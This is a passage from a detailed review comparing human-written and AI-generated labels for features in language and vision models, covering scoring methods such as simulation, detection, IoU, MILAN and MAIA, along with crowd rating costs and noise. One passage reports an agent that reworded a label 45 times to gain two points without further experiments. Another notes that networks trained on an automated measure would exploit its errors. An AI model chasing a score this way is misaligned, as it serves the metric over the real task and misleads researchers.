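The human labels scored about the same as those of the two larger models on fuzzing and detection but clearly higher on simulation, although Paulo and colleagues describe them all as similar. Three quarters of the human labels scored 0.32 or more on simulation, compared with only a quarter of Llama 70B's. Only the simulation score depends on how strongly a feature fires, so the human labels may have been better at conveying which tokens make it fire strongly.

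The ties on fuzzing and detection are weaker evidence than they look, because these scores vary little between labellers. Llama 70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama 8B, but its labels raise the median detection score by only 0.04. A smaller but real difference between a person and Llama 70B could therefore be lost in rounding. The columns also seem to cover different features, since the models labelled a test set of more than 500 for fuzzing and detection, while people labelled only 100.

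The choice of simulator could likewise explain part of the human labels' lead on simulation. When Paulo and colleagues replaced Llama 70B with Claude as the simulator and kept the labels the same, the median score rose from 0.29 to 0.33. That increase is more than half the gap between the scores of Llama's labels and the human ones. It is unknown whether the human labels would still score higher with Claude as the simulator.

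### Three attempts against twenty-five

Choi and colleagues at the interpretability start-up Transluce ran the most careful of these comparisons, using neurons in Llama 3.1 8B as the features. Four experts each labelled a few neurons. The one whose labels scored consistently higher, who was also an author of the report, then labelled 100 random neurons. This expert saw the same exemplars as the explainer, a version of GPT-4o mini that the team had trained on high-scoring labels.

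The expert could also check a label's simulation score and try again. The expert wrote an average of three labels per neuron and took six hours in all, or about 3.6 minutes per neuron. The explainer wrote 25 labels per neuron. For each neuron, Choi and colleagues selected the expert's and the explainer's best-scoring labels on one set of texts, then compared the two on fresh texts so that a chance match with the first set would not decide the result.

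The automated labels averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55, and the automated label was better for 75 of the 100 neurons. Choi and colleagues describe the automated labels in their summary as similar in quality to a human expert's, but claim in the heading of their detailed results that automated labels "out-perform" human ones.

Choi and colleagues had trained the simulator in this test, a small model, to predict activations from labels written by an explainer similar to the one being tested. This could have favored the automated labels, so they repeated the comparison with an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B as the simulator. The automated labels still scored higher, 0.38 to 0.34, but they won on 65 neurons rather than 75. Training the simulator on labels in a similar style probably accounted for some of their original advantage, but not all of it.

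The number of attempts probably mattered more. Choi and colleagues show five labels that their explainer proposed for a neuron that fires on word fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "CAB", with scores of 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. Only the last label was good, and someone who drew three of the five at random would miss it 40% of the time. A person who gets a score of 0.04 will try to improve the label rather than draw at random, but the explainer still had 22 more attempts per neuron than the person did.

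The study shows that an explainer with 25 cheap attempts and a filter can produce labels that match or slightly beat those an expert writes in a few minutes. This is useful for labeling every neuron in a model, since Choi and colleagues paid less than five cents per neuron. The result doesn't show that the explainer understands a neuron better than the expert does, because the two had different resources.

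### When the experts had better tools

The experts had more to work with in a project from the Fall 2025 cohort of SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research. Parkhamchuk and Payne first checked the labels that Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling library, produced for the first 50 features of an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B. They judged 19 of the labels (38%) to be failures.

Of the faulty labels that make up the 38%, seven described the feature's range badly, usually by being too broad or too narrow, and two were factually wrong. One of those two described a feature as detecting "short substrings" when it fired on tokens ending in "u". Another seven described the feature's input when the feature seemed to be about the model's next word, and three were unclear or far too long. Counting only the labels that misdescribed what makes the feature fire, nine of 50 failed, or 18%. Parkhamchuk and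 Payne judged the labels themselves, using their own criteria.

They then built an agent that could run experiments on a feature before labelling it, and asked interpretability researchers to label features by hand. The researchers used Neuronpedia, typed in test prompts and steered the model, which means that they turned a feature up or down and watched how the output changed. For 27 features all three labels have scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated labels and also did the scoring:

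| Who wrote the label | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability researchers | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The researchers had the best tools but the lowest scores, and they did best on only one of the 27 features. The summary at the top of the post makes the gap look larger than it is, because it compares the researchers' detection score of 58% with the overall averages of the agent and Delphi. The researchers' overall average was 68%, which is still far below the agent's 82% and Delphi's 84%.

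The two labels for one feature suggest that the scorer was largely at fault. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The human label covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and it scored 59%. If a scorer can sort 97.5% of the passages correctly by looking for "so far", then nearly all the passages where the feature fires must contain that phrase. A scorer that applied the human label correctly would have found them too. It could have lost points only on passages where the feature doesn't fire but "thus far" or "to date" appears, and these are rare in random text.

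For another feature, the human label described grammatical words used in nonstandard ways. Parkhamchuk and Payne found this label accurate when they tested it by hand, but it scored only 30.5% on detection, well below the 50% expected from guessing. A careful reader would be very unlikely to score so low with an accurate label, so either the scorer misapplied it or the hand test was too lenient.

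The embedding scores support the same conclusion. This method ranks the passages by their embedding similarity to the label, so no scorer has to apply the label as a rule. The human labels were less than two points behind, so they evidently described roughly the right texts. But embedding similarity is a poor guide to finer differences, so the small gap doesn't prove that the human labels were as good as the others in detail.

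Parkhamchuk and Payne attribute the human labels' low scores to the care that went into writing them. A feature's strongest activations often appear to follow a clear pattern, but the weaker ones, which make up more than 98% of the total, are much noisier. A researcher who tries to cover them writes a label full of qualifications, which make the scorer less accurate. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the human labels better than the automated ones. They may be right, but the researchers wrote their labels to meet the same criteria used to judge them better, and no independent reader checked that judgment.

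They also suggest that the scores have a ceiling because many SAE features have no clean one-sentence description. This would explain why an agent with many tools did no better than Delphi. It doesn't explain the researchers' 58%, since labels that are all close to a ceiling should get similar scores. The way the best score varies between features supports a ceiling more directly. The best of the three labels averaged 91.6% for the five features that fired mostly on a single token, and 76.7% for the five whose firing was most spread out. Ten features are too few to say how general this is.

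### Equal scores and equal quality

Two labels with equal scores were equally useful to one particular model on one particular test. Concluding that they are equally good requires assuming that the model reads both equally well. That assumption was badly wrong for "so far", and there are signs that it was wrong to a lesser degree elsewhere.

Choi and colleagues show a pair of labels for a neuron that fires on text about reinforcement learning, a way of training models by trial and error. The automated label mentions technical terms related to reinforcement learning, with three examples in brackets. The human label also mentions terms related to reinforcement learning, but lists seven. Most readers would take the labels to mean the same thing, yet the automated one scored 0.83 and the human one 0.74. This gap of 0.09 is larger than the average gap of 0.06 across the whole comparison. One pair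 proves little, but it shows that differences of this size can come from the choice of examples, and someone writing a label to inform other people has no reason to choose examples with a simulator in mind.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge the risk that a simulator trained on labels and activations may pick up links between the two that make no sense to people, and then give high scores to labels that people find harder to interpret. Their fresh test texts don't protect against this, because the simulator has the same quirks on any text. EleutherAI notes that its own human labels were not always written to score highly on fuzzing and detection, and suggests that labels people find good might need different measures.

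A labeller that aims for a high score can raise it without learning anything new about the feature. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent once reworded a label 45 times in a row, trying to gain two points, and ran no further experiments on the feature. As they adjusted its instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's, because labels like those scored well. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept whichever scored highest then beat both the agent and Delphi.

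The other common explanation for human labels that only equal a model's, or fall short, is lack of time or data, which fits some of the comparisons well but not all. Choi's expert had far fewer attempts than the explainer, and Yun and colleagues could not revise their labels against SASC's score. But the SPAR researchers had better tools than Delphi and did worst of all, while OpenAI's contractors beat GPT-4. More time would help only if people used it to write labels the scorer can apply, and the SPAR researchers used theirs to add detail that the scorer could not apply.

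A fairly inexpensive experiment could separate the effect of a label's style on its score from the effect of its content. A language model could rewrite each human label in the explainer's usual style, without seeing the feature or adding anything, and the researchers could score both versions. If the rewritten labels scored much higher, the original gap was mostly due to phrasing. Giving human and model labelers the same number of attempts and using simulators from several companies would also help. None of the five comparisons does all of this, so "similar quality" reasonably summarizes the scores but is a rather bold claim about the labels themselves.

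### High scores with high error rates

Huang, Geiger and colleagues found in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that bad labels can also score well. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose GPT-4 labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. Labels that score this high are the top 0.6% of all the labels, and OpenAI took them to account for most of a neuron's strongest activity.

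They tested each label for two kinds of error. They checked whether the neuron fires on everything the label covers by having GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each one in a sentence. To check whether the label covers everything the neuron fires on, they searched a large corpus for words that made the neuron fire and had GPT-3.5 decide whether those words fit the label. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and found over 95% valid.

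The labels had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50, so the neurons did not fire on about a third of the text that their labels covered, and the labels missed half of the text on which the neurons fired. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and one labelled as responding to reflexive pronouns fired on "themselves" but not on "herself".

The recall figure may somewhat understate the labels' quality, because any activation above zero counted as a firing, and a label that describes only the strong activations will miss many faint ones. But precision would have been even lower with a higher threshold, because fewer of the sentences would have counted as firings.

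Such labels could score 0.8 because each simulation score rested on only ten test texts, five strongly activating and five random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". The error lowers the score only if one of the test texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the chance that any of the five random texts will contain it is about 0.5%.

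Among these 300 labels, which all had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, a higher score did not go with fewer errors (correlation −0.1). With so little variation in the scores, a correlation would be hard to detect, and the score might still separate good labels from terrible ones.

Paulo and colleagues later addressed parts of this problem. They draw their firing passages from the whole range of activation, which exposes labels that fit only the strongest cases. They also use 100 random silent passages instead of five, but this does much less to expose labels that are too broad. In the "2001" example, the chance that at least one of the 100 contains the year is still under 10%, and if one did, a mistake on it would lower the detection score across all 200 passages by half a point.

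EleutherAI ran a test closer to the one Huang and colleagues used. It asked a model to write ten examples from each label, then checked whether they made the feature fire. For a significant fraction of labels, the examples did not. EleutherAI could not tell how often a bad label caused the failure, because the model may also have been too weak to write suitable examples.

To test for the causal role that Huang and colleagues had looked for in vain, Paulo and colleagues introduced an intervention score. They strengthen a feature while the model writes, then measure how much more probable the label seems to a second model after it reads this text than after it reads text written without the change:

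S = average of log p(label | altered text) − average of log p(label | ordinary text)

A strong enough intervention on a feature can make any model repeat itself, and a label describing that effect would be easy to guess. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at equal intervention strength, measured by how much the intervention changes the model's next-word predictions.

On this score, real SAE features did better than features from an SAE with random weights. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better than those with high ones, so some features that look hard to label may be hard to label only by their input. One Gemma feature has no simple description based on the text that activates it, but when Paulo and colleagues strengthened it, the model produced words related to reputation.

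Neither the comparison between people and Llama nor the SPAR project used the intervention score, which might have changed some of the SPAR results. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they looked at are mainly about output. The human label for one of these described it as predicting a next word related to applications, while Delphi's label described the preceding text. On detection, which tests only where a feature fires, the human label scored 55% and Delphi's scored 85.5%.

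## Scoring human and model labels for vision-model features

Researchers compared human and automated labels for image models in 2017, six years before OpenAI did so for language models. Images make labeling convenient because a person can take in 15 examples at a glance. But many neurons in an image model respond to edges, textures or arrangements that have no common name.

### Matching neurons to a list of concepts

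A convolutional network passes small filters over an image. Each filter counts as one neuron, and its activations form a map of how strongly it responds at each position. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared these maps with Broden, a collection of images that marks which pixels belong to each of 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours.

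For each neuron, Bau and colleagues took the regions with the strongest 0.5% of its activations. They then measured how well these regions, M, matched the regions L that belong to each concept:

IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

IoU stands for intersection over union, the area that the neuron's regions and the concept both cover divided by the area that either covers. If a neuron's regions cover 1,000 pixels, cats cover 3,000, and 800 pixels belong to both, the score for "cat" is 800 / 3,200, or 0.25. The neuron's label is the concept with the highest score, if that score is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size would pass it by sharing about 8% of their area.

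The human labels came from an earlier study of AlexNet, a network with five convolutional layers, which the researchers had trained to recognise scenes. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) explain the labelling in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the same work. Three raters looked at the image patches that most activated each neuron, and each wrote a short phrase and gave a confidence score. The researchers kept the most common phrase or, if the raters disagreed, the most confident one. Raters then checked these phrases, and the comparison included only neurons whose phrase they accepted.

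In the comparison, crowd workers saw 15 images with the neuron's regions highlighted and voted on whether a phrase described most of them. They did not know whether the phrase came from a person or the program.

| Layer | Neurons compared | Human label accepted | Network Dissection label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
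| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The human labels did better in every layer, by 20 to 45 percentage points. The gap was still large in the highest layer, where the human labels scored 91% and those of Bau and colleagues scored 71%, though Bau and colleagues call the two comparable there.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of neurons, because the table includes only those whose human labels, unlike the program's, had already passed a vote. In that vote, raters accepted the human labels for 76% of all the neurons in layer 5. The program's rate across the whole layer would be 54% if all its labels for the excluded neurons were bad, and 71% if they were as good as the rest. Without the selection, the gap in layer 5 would probably have been between 5 and 22 points. The same calculation for layer 1 gives 22 to 37 points, so people would still have been well ahead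 in that layer.

The program did best at labeling neurons that detect things with everyday names. Zhou and colleagues report that in layer 5, raters accepted 75% of its labels for neurons that detect objects, compared with 90% of the human labels. For neurons that detect textures, raters accepted 39% of the program's labels and 96% of the human ones.

### What a fixed list leaves out

A program that chooses labels from a list can't give the right label if the list doesn't contain it. For one neuron, the human label was "horizontal lines" and the program's was "crosswalk". A crosswalk contains parallel lines, but someone who read that label wouldn't expect the neuron to fire on a bookshelf or a window blind.

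Broden also drops position words such as "left" and "top" from its sources' labels. A black region that one source marks as "left front cat leg" is labeled "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden. As a result, no neuron can get a label that distinguishes left legs from right ones.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended the approach by joining concepts with "and", "or" and "not". This helps describe a neuron that fires on two unrelated things, but it doesn't add new concepts or relations. For example, one neuron fires on grass near animals but not on grass alone. The formula "grass and animal" doesn't describe it, because hardly any pixel belongs to both.

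### Sixty thousand human labels

To get free-text labels, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) first collected human ones in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. For each of about 20,000 neurons from seven image models, they showed three crowd workers the 15 images that activated the neuron most strongly, with the activating regions highlighted. They asked each worker to summarise everything in those regions in one sentence. Each label took about 30 seconds to write.

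The three workers often wrote different labels. They labelled one neuron "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". The second label is probably the most useful, since it covers the other two, but the third may be what a person notices first. For another neuron, all three mentioned pairs of things, though one wrote only about the edges of round ones.

Hernandez and colleagues used these labels to train an automated labeller, MILAN. Ordinary captioning software looks for the most probable description d of a set of exemplars E, which tends to produce safe, general labels. MILAN instead looks for the description with the highest pointwise mutual information:

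pmi(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

Here p(d | E) is the probability that a person who sees these exemplars would write d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would write d for any neuron. The difference is large when the exemplars make a description much more likely than usual. MILAN estimates the first probability with a captioning model and the second with a language model, both trained on the human labels.

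In practice, subtracting the whole of log p(d) produced clumsy sentences, because it penalised common words such as "the". MILAN therefore takes 50 candidates with a high p(d | E) and ranks them with only a fifth of the penalty:

wpmi(d) = log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d)

Suppose the neuron for grass near animals has two candidate labels, with these invented probabilities:

| Candidate label | Probability given the exemplars | Probability for any neuron | Ordinary captioning | Full PMI | Weighted PMI |
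|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Animals" | 0.10 | 0.05 | −2.30 | 0.69 | −1.70 |
| "Grass near animals" | 0.05 | 0.001 | −3.00 | 3.91 | −1.61 |

Ordinary captioning would choose "animals". Full PMI scores the more specific label, "grass near animals", much higher than "animals", and weighted PMI scores it only slightly higher. If the captioning model had assigned "grass near animals" a slightly lower probability, MILAN would have chosen "animals".

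### MILAN agrees with people more than they agree with each other

Hernandez and colleagues trained MILAN without the human labels for one network, had it label that network's features, and compared its labels with the human ones. They measured agreement with BERTScore, which matches each word in one label to the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities. The networks had learned from two photograph collections, ImageNet (objects) and Places (scenes).

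| Network | People with each other | Network Dissection with people | Captioning without PMI with people | MILAN with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, Places | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet, Places | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

On all four networks, MILAN's labels agree with people's labels more than people's labels agree with each other. This may be because MILAN is more consistent than people are, as GPT-5-mini may have been in the study of directions. MILAN's labels are also shorter than the human ones (2.7 words against 4.5) and use fewer different words (about 1,000 against 4,600), and a short, typical label has a good chance of overlapping with each person's label.

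The difference could also come from the calculation. Hernandez and colleagues don't say whether they computed the two kinds of agreement the same way. If they compared MILAN's label with whichever of the three human labels was closest, as researchers often do when they have several reference texts, that alone would raise its score.

BERTScore also seems to be a coarse measure. By this measure, Network Dissection's one-word labels match human labels about as well as human labels match each other, yet the raters in 2017 accepted far fewer of its labels than human labels. In one randomly chosen example, a person wrote "horizontal lines" and MILAN wrote "diagonal lines". BERTScore probably rates those labels as similar, although they would describe different neurons.

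Some of MILAN's mistakes were obvious without a score. It labelled a neuron "noodle dishes" where a person had written "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects", apparently because brass instruments look a little like noodles. It gave the vague label "similar color patterns" instead of "sea life", and "athletes" instead of "the crowd", describing what was next to the highlighted region.

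Hernandez and colleagues present the agreement scores mainly as a sanity check on MILAN's models, not as evidence that the labels are reliable or useful. This seems right, because MILAN was trained on labels from people who saw only 15 exemplars, so it would probably repeat their mistakes. *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating labels, also notes that MILAN's reliance on this one set of annotations limits its use elsewhere.

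### An agent and eight researchers with the same tools

MAIA, the agent from the first section, tests its labels on new images before settling on one. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues built it on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images (*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, 2024). MAIA writes short programs that retrieve the 15 images that activate a neuron most strongly, generate images from text, edit images and record the neuron's activations. If a neuron seems to detect bow ties, for instance, MAIA can generate images of a bow tie on a pet and on a child, then check whether the neuron fires on both.

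Eight interpretability researchers received the same instructions and tools, wrote their own programs, and gave their labels in the same format. They typically ran seven rounds of experiments on a neuron, but as many as 39 on a difficult one. MAIA and MILAN each labelled 100 neurons from each of three networks. The researchers labelled a quarter of these, with one person per neuron.

To score the labels, Rott Shaham and colleagues first gave each one to GPT-4, which wrote seven descriptions of images that should activate the neuron strongly and seven of unrelated images. For the label "intricate masks", the first group included a Venetian mask and the second a red bus. The researchers then pooled the 42 descriptions for each neuron's three labels.

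A fresh copy of GPT-4 then read one label at a time and picked the seven descriptions in the pool that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it worst. DALL-E 3, an image generator, turned these into images, and the researchers recorded the neuron's average activation on each group. A good label should give a high average for the best-fitting images and a low one for the worst-fitting images.

The shared pool exposes labels that are too narrow. If a neuron fires on trains and dogs but its label is only "trains", GPT-4 may pick a picture of a dog as a neutral image, and the neuron will fire on it. SASC's score did not include this check.

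The pool is worse at exposing labels that are too broad, and can even hide them. Suppose a neuron fires only on dogs, and MAIA labels it "animals" while the researcher writes "dogs". When GPT-4 looks for descriptions that fit "animals", it will find the descriptions of dogs that came from the researcher's label, and the broad label will score better than it would alone. The pool also can't reveal anything that all three labels missed, because nobody would have suggested an image of it.

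### The scores, and what the averages hide

The table gives the average activation on images that fit the label, then on neutral images. ResNet-152 is an image classifier, DINO learned from images without labels, and CLIP learned to match images with captions. Some of the DINO averages that Rott Shaham and colleagues report don't match their results by layer, so the DINO row averages the layer results, weighted by the number of neurons in each layer.

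| Network | MILAN | MAIA | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 / 1.42 | 3.50 / 1.33 | 4.15 / 1.34 |
| DINO | 1.03 / −0.32 | 1.93 / −0.22 | 2.75 / −0.55 |
| CLIP | 2.79 / 1.74 | 3.41 / 1.75 | 3.29 / 1.89 |

MAIA beat MILAN on all three networks. The researchers were clearly ahead of MAIA on ResNet, and on DINO too if the results by layer are correct, but the printed average for the researchers on DINO is 1.97, which would mean a tie with MAIA. Rott Shaham and colleagues describe MAIA as often on a par with the researchers, which is a fair summary only for CLIP.

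The researchers labelled only 25 neurons per network, but their lead doesn't seem to come from an easier set. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that on just those neurons, MAIA's average for fitting images was 3.56 on ResNet, 1.98 on DINO and 3.62 on CLIP, close to its averages for all 100.

A few neurons with large activations can dominate an average, so Rott Shaham and colleagues divided each neuron's activations by their 95th percentile on the two networks where this made sense. The researchers' labels then scored 2.34 to MAIA's 1.63 on ResNet, and 1.4 to MAIA's 1.9 on CLIP. Such large differences in opposite directions would be unexpected if people and MAIA were simply equally good.

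Layer depth explains much of this. In each of the seven deepest of the 15 layers tested, images that fitted the researchers' labels activated the neurons more than images that fitted MAIA's. MAIA's labels scored higher in seven of the eight earlier layers.

The results for the early layers are weak evidence about either labeller, because images chosen to fit a label did not reliably score higher than neutral images. In CLIP's first group of layers, the images chosen to fit MAIA's labels averaged 2.10 and its neutral images 2.07. For the researchers' labels, the matching images averaged 1.65 and the neutral images 2.15. Early neurons tend to respond to simple things such as edges and colours, which also appear in images GPT-4 meant to be neutral, such as a picture of a red bus.

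The deeper layers are therefore the better comparison, and the researchers' labels seem somewhat better there, but the evidence is thin. The researchers labelled only five to ten neurons in each of these layers, and the margin in CLIP's last group was just 4.92 to 4.90. About 70% of their lead on DINO comes from roughly six neurons in a single layer.

The choice of tools affected scores about as much as the choice of labeller. When MAIA ran its experiments with DALL-E 3 instead of an older image generator, its average score rose from 3.56 to 4.64 on ResNet and from 3.62 to 4.34 on CLIP, above the researchers' scores on both. Its average fell slightly on DINO. But DALL-E 3 also generated the test images, so MAIA may have benefited from experimenting with the same kind of image.

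Experiments can also make a label worse. MAIA once generated an underwater image that activated a neuron more than any of the neuron's exemplars. It then stopped testing and wrote a label that fitted that one image too closely. Rott Shaham and colleagues call this confirmation bias and say MAIA still needs people to catch such mistakes.

### Neurons with a known answer

Nobody knows the right label for a neuron in a trained network, so none of the comparisons so far can show that a label is correct. Rott Shaham and colleagues therefore built 85 artificial neurons whose behaviour they specified in advance. Each consists of an object detector and a program that outlines whatever the detector finds. About half respond to one concept, such as "tail". Some respond to either of two concepts, such as trucks or trains, and others to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash.

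MAIA and MILAN labelled these neurons, and the researchers again labelled a quarter of them. Crowd workers then saw the true label with two of the others and chose the one that matched it better. Ten people judged each pair:

| Comparison | Share of votes for the first |
|---|---|
| MAIA against MILAN | 73% |
| Researchers against MILAN | 83% |
| MAIA against researchers | 53% |

Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that the judges slightly preferred MAIA's labels to the researchers'. They report a margin of error of about a tenth of a percentage point, which can't be right for a sample this small. A quarter of 85 neurons, with ten votes each, gives about 210 votes and a margin of roughly seven points, so the 53% is a tie. The other two rows suggest that the researchers' labels may even have been a little better, since they beat MILAN's by more than MAIA's did, though only on the neurons the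 researchers had labelled.

Researchers can tell that a human label is wrong if they know the correct one. One person labelled an AlexNet neuron "windows" and Network Dissection labelled it "chequered", but comparing the labels shows only that they differ. If the neuron were artificial, the researchers could look up which label was correct, or find that both were wrong. They would also know that a short correct label exists, so they couldn't blame a wrong label on the neuron being too messy to describe.

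The judges' task makes only partial use of this advantage, because they chose the closer of two labels without judging whether either was right. For the neuron "tail", one pair of labels was "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". The first is clearly closer, but it is too narrow if the neuron also fires on smooth tails. A tie between MAIA and the researchers could mean that both were usually right or that both made mistakes of this size. The judges could have distinguished these cases by marking each label as right, too broad, too narrow or wrong.

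Artificial neurons are also easier to label than real ones. Rott Shaham and colleagues took the concepts from the human labels in MILANNOTATIONS and kept only those that the detector could find reliably, so every artificial neuron responds to something that a person has already put into words. The set has no edge detectors and no neurons that respond to a pattern of spokes in both flowers and bicycle wheels. Good labels for "tail" and "pizza" neurons don't show that MAIA or a person can describe these missing kinds.

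### Since 2024

Little work from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare automated labels for vision models with new human-written ones. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports a large crowd study, but it compares five automated methods with each other. Other work builds on MAIA. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) uses tools similar to MAIA's, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of GPT-4V, and *AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA to label SAE features. GPT-4V and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are now well out of date, and a current model might run better experiments than GPT-4V did in 2024. Human labelers would probably also do better with a current image generator.

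Some recent work tests labels without comparing them with human ones. In *Letting the neural code speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) had a program describe neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys, using computer models of the neurons, and then generated images from the descriptions. In one region, V4, these images drove 96% of the neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images. This is strong evidence that the descriptions contain something the neurons respond to, but a description that is too narrow could also pass the test.

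## Can a language model stand in for human raters of labels?

Language models scored most of the labels compared so far, and people rated only some of them. That is reasonable if a model rates labels roughly as people would, which depends on what the raters have to decide and how reliable people's own ratings are.

### Two questions for a rater

In an exemplar rating, the rater sees a label next to the feature's exemplars and judges whether the label fits. Crowd workers voted on Network Dissection's labels this way in 2017. In a prediction rating, the rater sees the label and some new inputs, and picks the ones that match the label. The researchers then check whether the feature fires on those inputs.

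Exemplar ratings are too high for labels that are overly broad or incomplete. The invented feature fires on "stop" after "don't", "can't" or "won't", but suppose its ten strongest exemplars all contain "don't stop". The new inputs are the twenty snippets from the first section.

| Label | Exemplars it fits | New snippets sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" (too broad) | 10 of 10 | 15 of 20 |
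| "Stop" after "don't" (too narrow) | 10 of 10 | 16 of 20 |
| "Stop" after "don't", "can't" or "won't" (right) | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 |

Even a careful rater would accept all three labels in an exemplar rating, because no exemplar contradicts any of them. The same thing can happen with images. In *Beyond Top Activations*, the crowd study of vision labels from the last section, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues show a neuron that fires on both trains and invertebrates. If the images that activate it most all happened to show trains, raters would approve the label "trains".

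A language model can answer either question. The detection score, for example, is a prediction rating made by a model. People could do the same task, and Paulo and Belrose point out that simple tests like this suit human raters better than simulation does.

The main reasons to use a model are to save time and money. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* argues that slow, costly human ratings hold research back, and that researchers could train networks to be more interpretable by optimising an automated measure directly. This training would need an especially accurate measure, because a network trained to score well will also learn to exploit the measure's errors.

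### What crowd ratings cost and how noisy they are

Oikarinen and colleagues wanted prediction ratings that cover all of a neuron's activations, including weak ones. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In each task, a worker saw a concept label and 15 images and selected the images that contained the concept. A task cost six cents, including fees, and took about 15 seconds.

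At that price, having three workers rate each of the 50,000 images in a test set would cost about $600 for one label of one neuron. A study of a few thousand neurons could cost about $1 million.

The workers were also wrong about 23% of the time, which matters a lot when a concept is rare. Suppose the label is "ibex" and 50 of the 50,000 images show one. At that error rate, workers would correctly mark about 38 of the ibexes and wrongly mark about 11,500 other images.

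Much of this noise came from the workers rather than the task. In a trial with ten neurons, the workers' kappa was 0.395, while three of the researchers reached 0.774 when rating images for the same neurons. In the main study, the workers' kappa was lower, at 0.274 for one network and 0.191 for the other. Some labels also made agreement harder, because raters couldn't tell whether an image matched them. For example, MAIA, the agent from the last section, sometimes answered "Undetermined Selectivity".

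A model's agreement with people therefore depends heavily on which people. Even a perfect judge would match these workers on only 77% of images.

### Which images to rate, and how much each one counts

Oikarinen and colleagues score a label by the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the concept:

ρ = (1/N) Σ āᵢ c̄ᵢ

Here N is the number of images. For image i, āᵢ is the activation and c̄ᵢ is the presence of the concept (1 or 0), each after subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation.

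A small random sample of images would estimate this correlation badly. For the ibex label, only about one in six random samples of 180 images would contain any ibex. It is better to rate images for which āᵢc̄ᵢ is large in absolute value, since they contribute most to the sum. However, choosing those images requires knowing c̄ᵢ, which the raters are supposed to find out.

The researchers got around this by having SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, guess where the concept appears. They drew 80% of the images according to SigLIP's guesses and 20% at random:

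q(x) = 0.8 q_SigLIP(x) + 0.2 p(x)

In this formula, p(x) is the chance of picking image x in a purely random draw. The random 20% matters because SigLIP may overlook some images that show the concept, and those images might otherwise never enter the sample.

The sample now contains far too many ibexes, and weighting each rating by p(x)/q(x) corrects for this. Suppose half of the 180 images show an ibex. Each ibex image was 500 times as likely to be drawn as in a random sample, so its rating counts for 1/500. Each other image was about half as likely to be drawn, so its rating counts about double. The weights of the 90 ibex images then add up to 0.18 and those of the other 90 to about 180, which restores the true ibex share of 0.1%.

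Guided sampling cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 13, but the benefit varied between neurons. In one test, SigLIP recognised the concepts of about half of the 2,048 neurons almost perfectly. For these neurons, correlations estimated from 180 guided images had an average error of 9%, compared with 68% for random images. For the 217 neurons whose concepts SigLIP could hardly recognise, the error was 27% with either method. Guided sampling therefore helps most with concepts that a model could probably have judged without people.

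### Combining noisy ratings

The weights magnify the effect of mistakes. In the ibex example, a wrong "yes" on an ordinary image counts 1,000 times as much as a correct "yes" on an ibex. A majority vote among three workers reduces the errors, but not enough. With a 23% error rate, at least two of the three will still see an ibex in about one in seven images without one.

Oikarinen and colleagues instead calculate the probability that the concept is present, given the ratings R:

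P(C | R) = P(R | C)P(C) / [P(R | C)P(C) + P(R | not C)P(not C)]

P(C) is the prior, the probability of C before anyone has rated the image. They tried both a 5% prior for every image and priors that SigLIP computed for each image. The table applies the formula to three workers who are each wrong 23% of the time. The 90% prior is an example of a fairly confident SigLIP estimate.

| Workers who say yes | Majority vote | Flat prior of 5% | SigLIP prior of 90% |
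|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | present | 66% | >99% |
| 2 of 3 | present | 15% | 97% |
| 1 of 3 | absent | 2% | 73% |
| 0 of 3 | absent | 0.1% | 19% |

With the flat prior, two votes out of three are not enough to conclude that a rare concept is present, because two raters are more likely to be mistaken than the concept is to appear. One vote is enough with a confident SigLIP prior, even though the other two raters disagree. The results of a crowd study that uses this prior therefore depend partly on a model's judgment.

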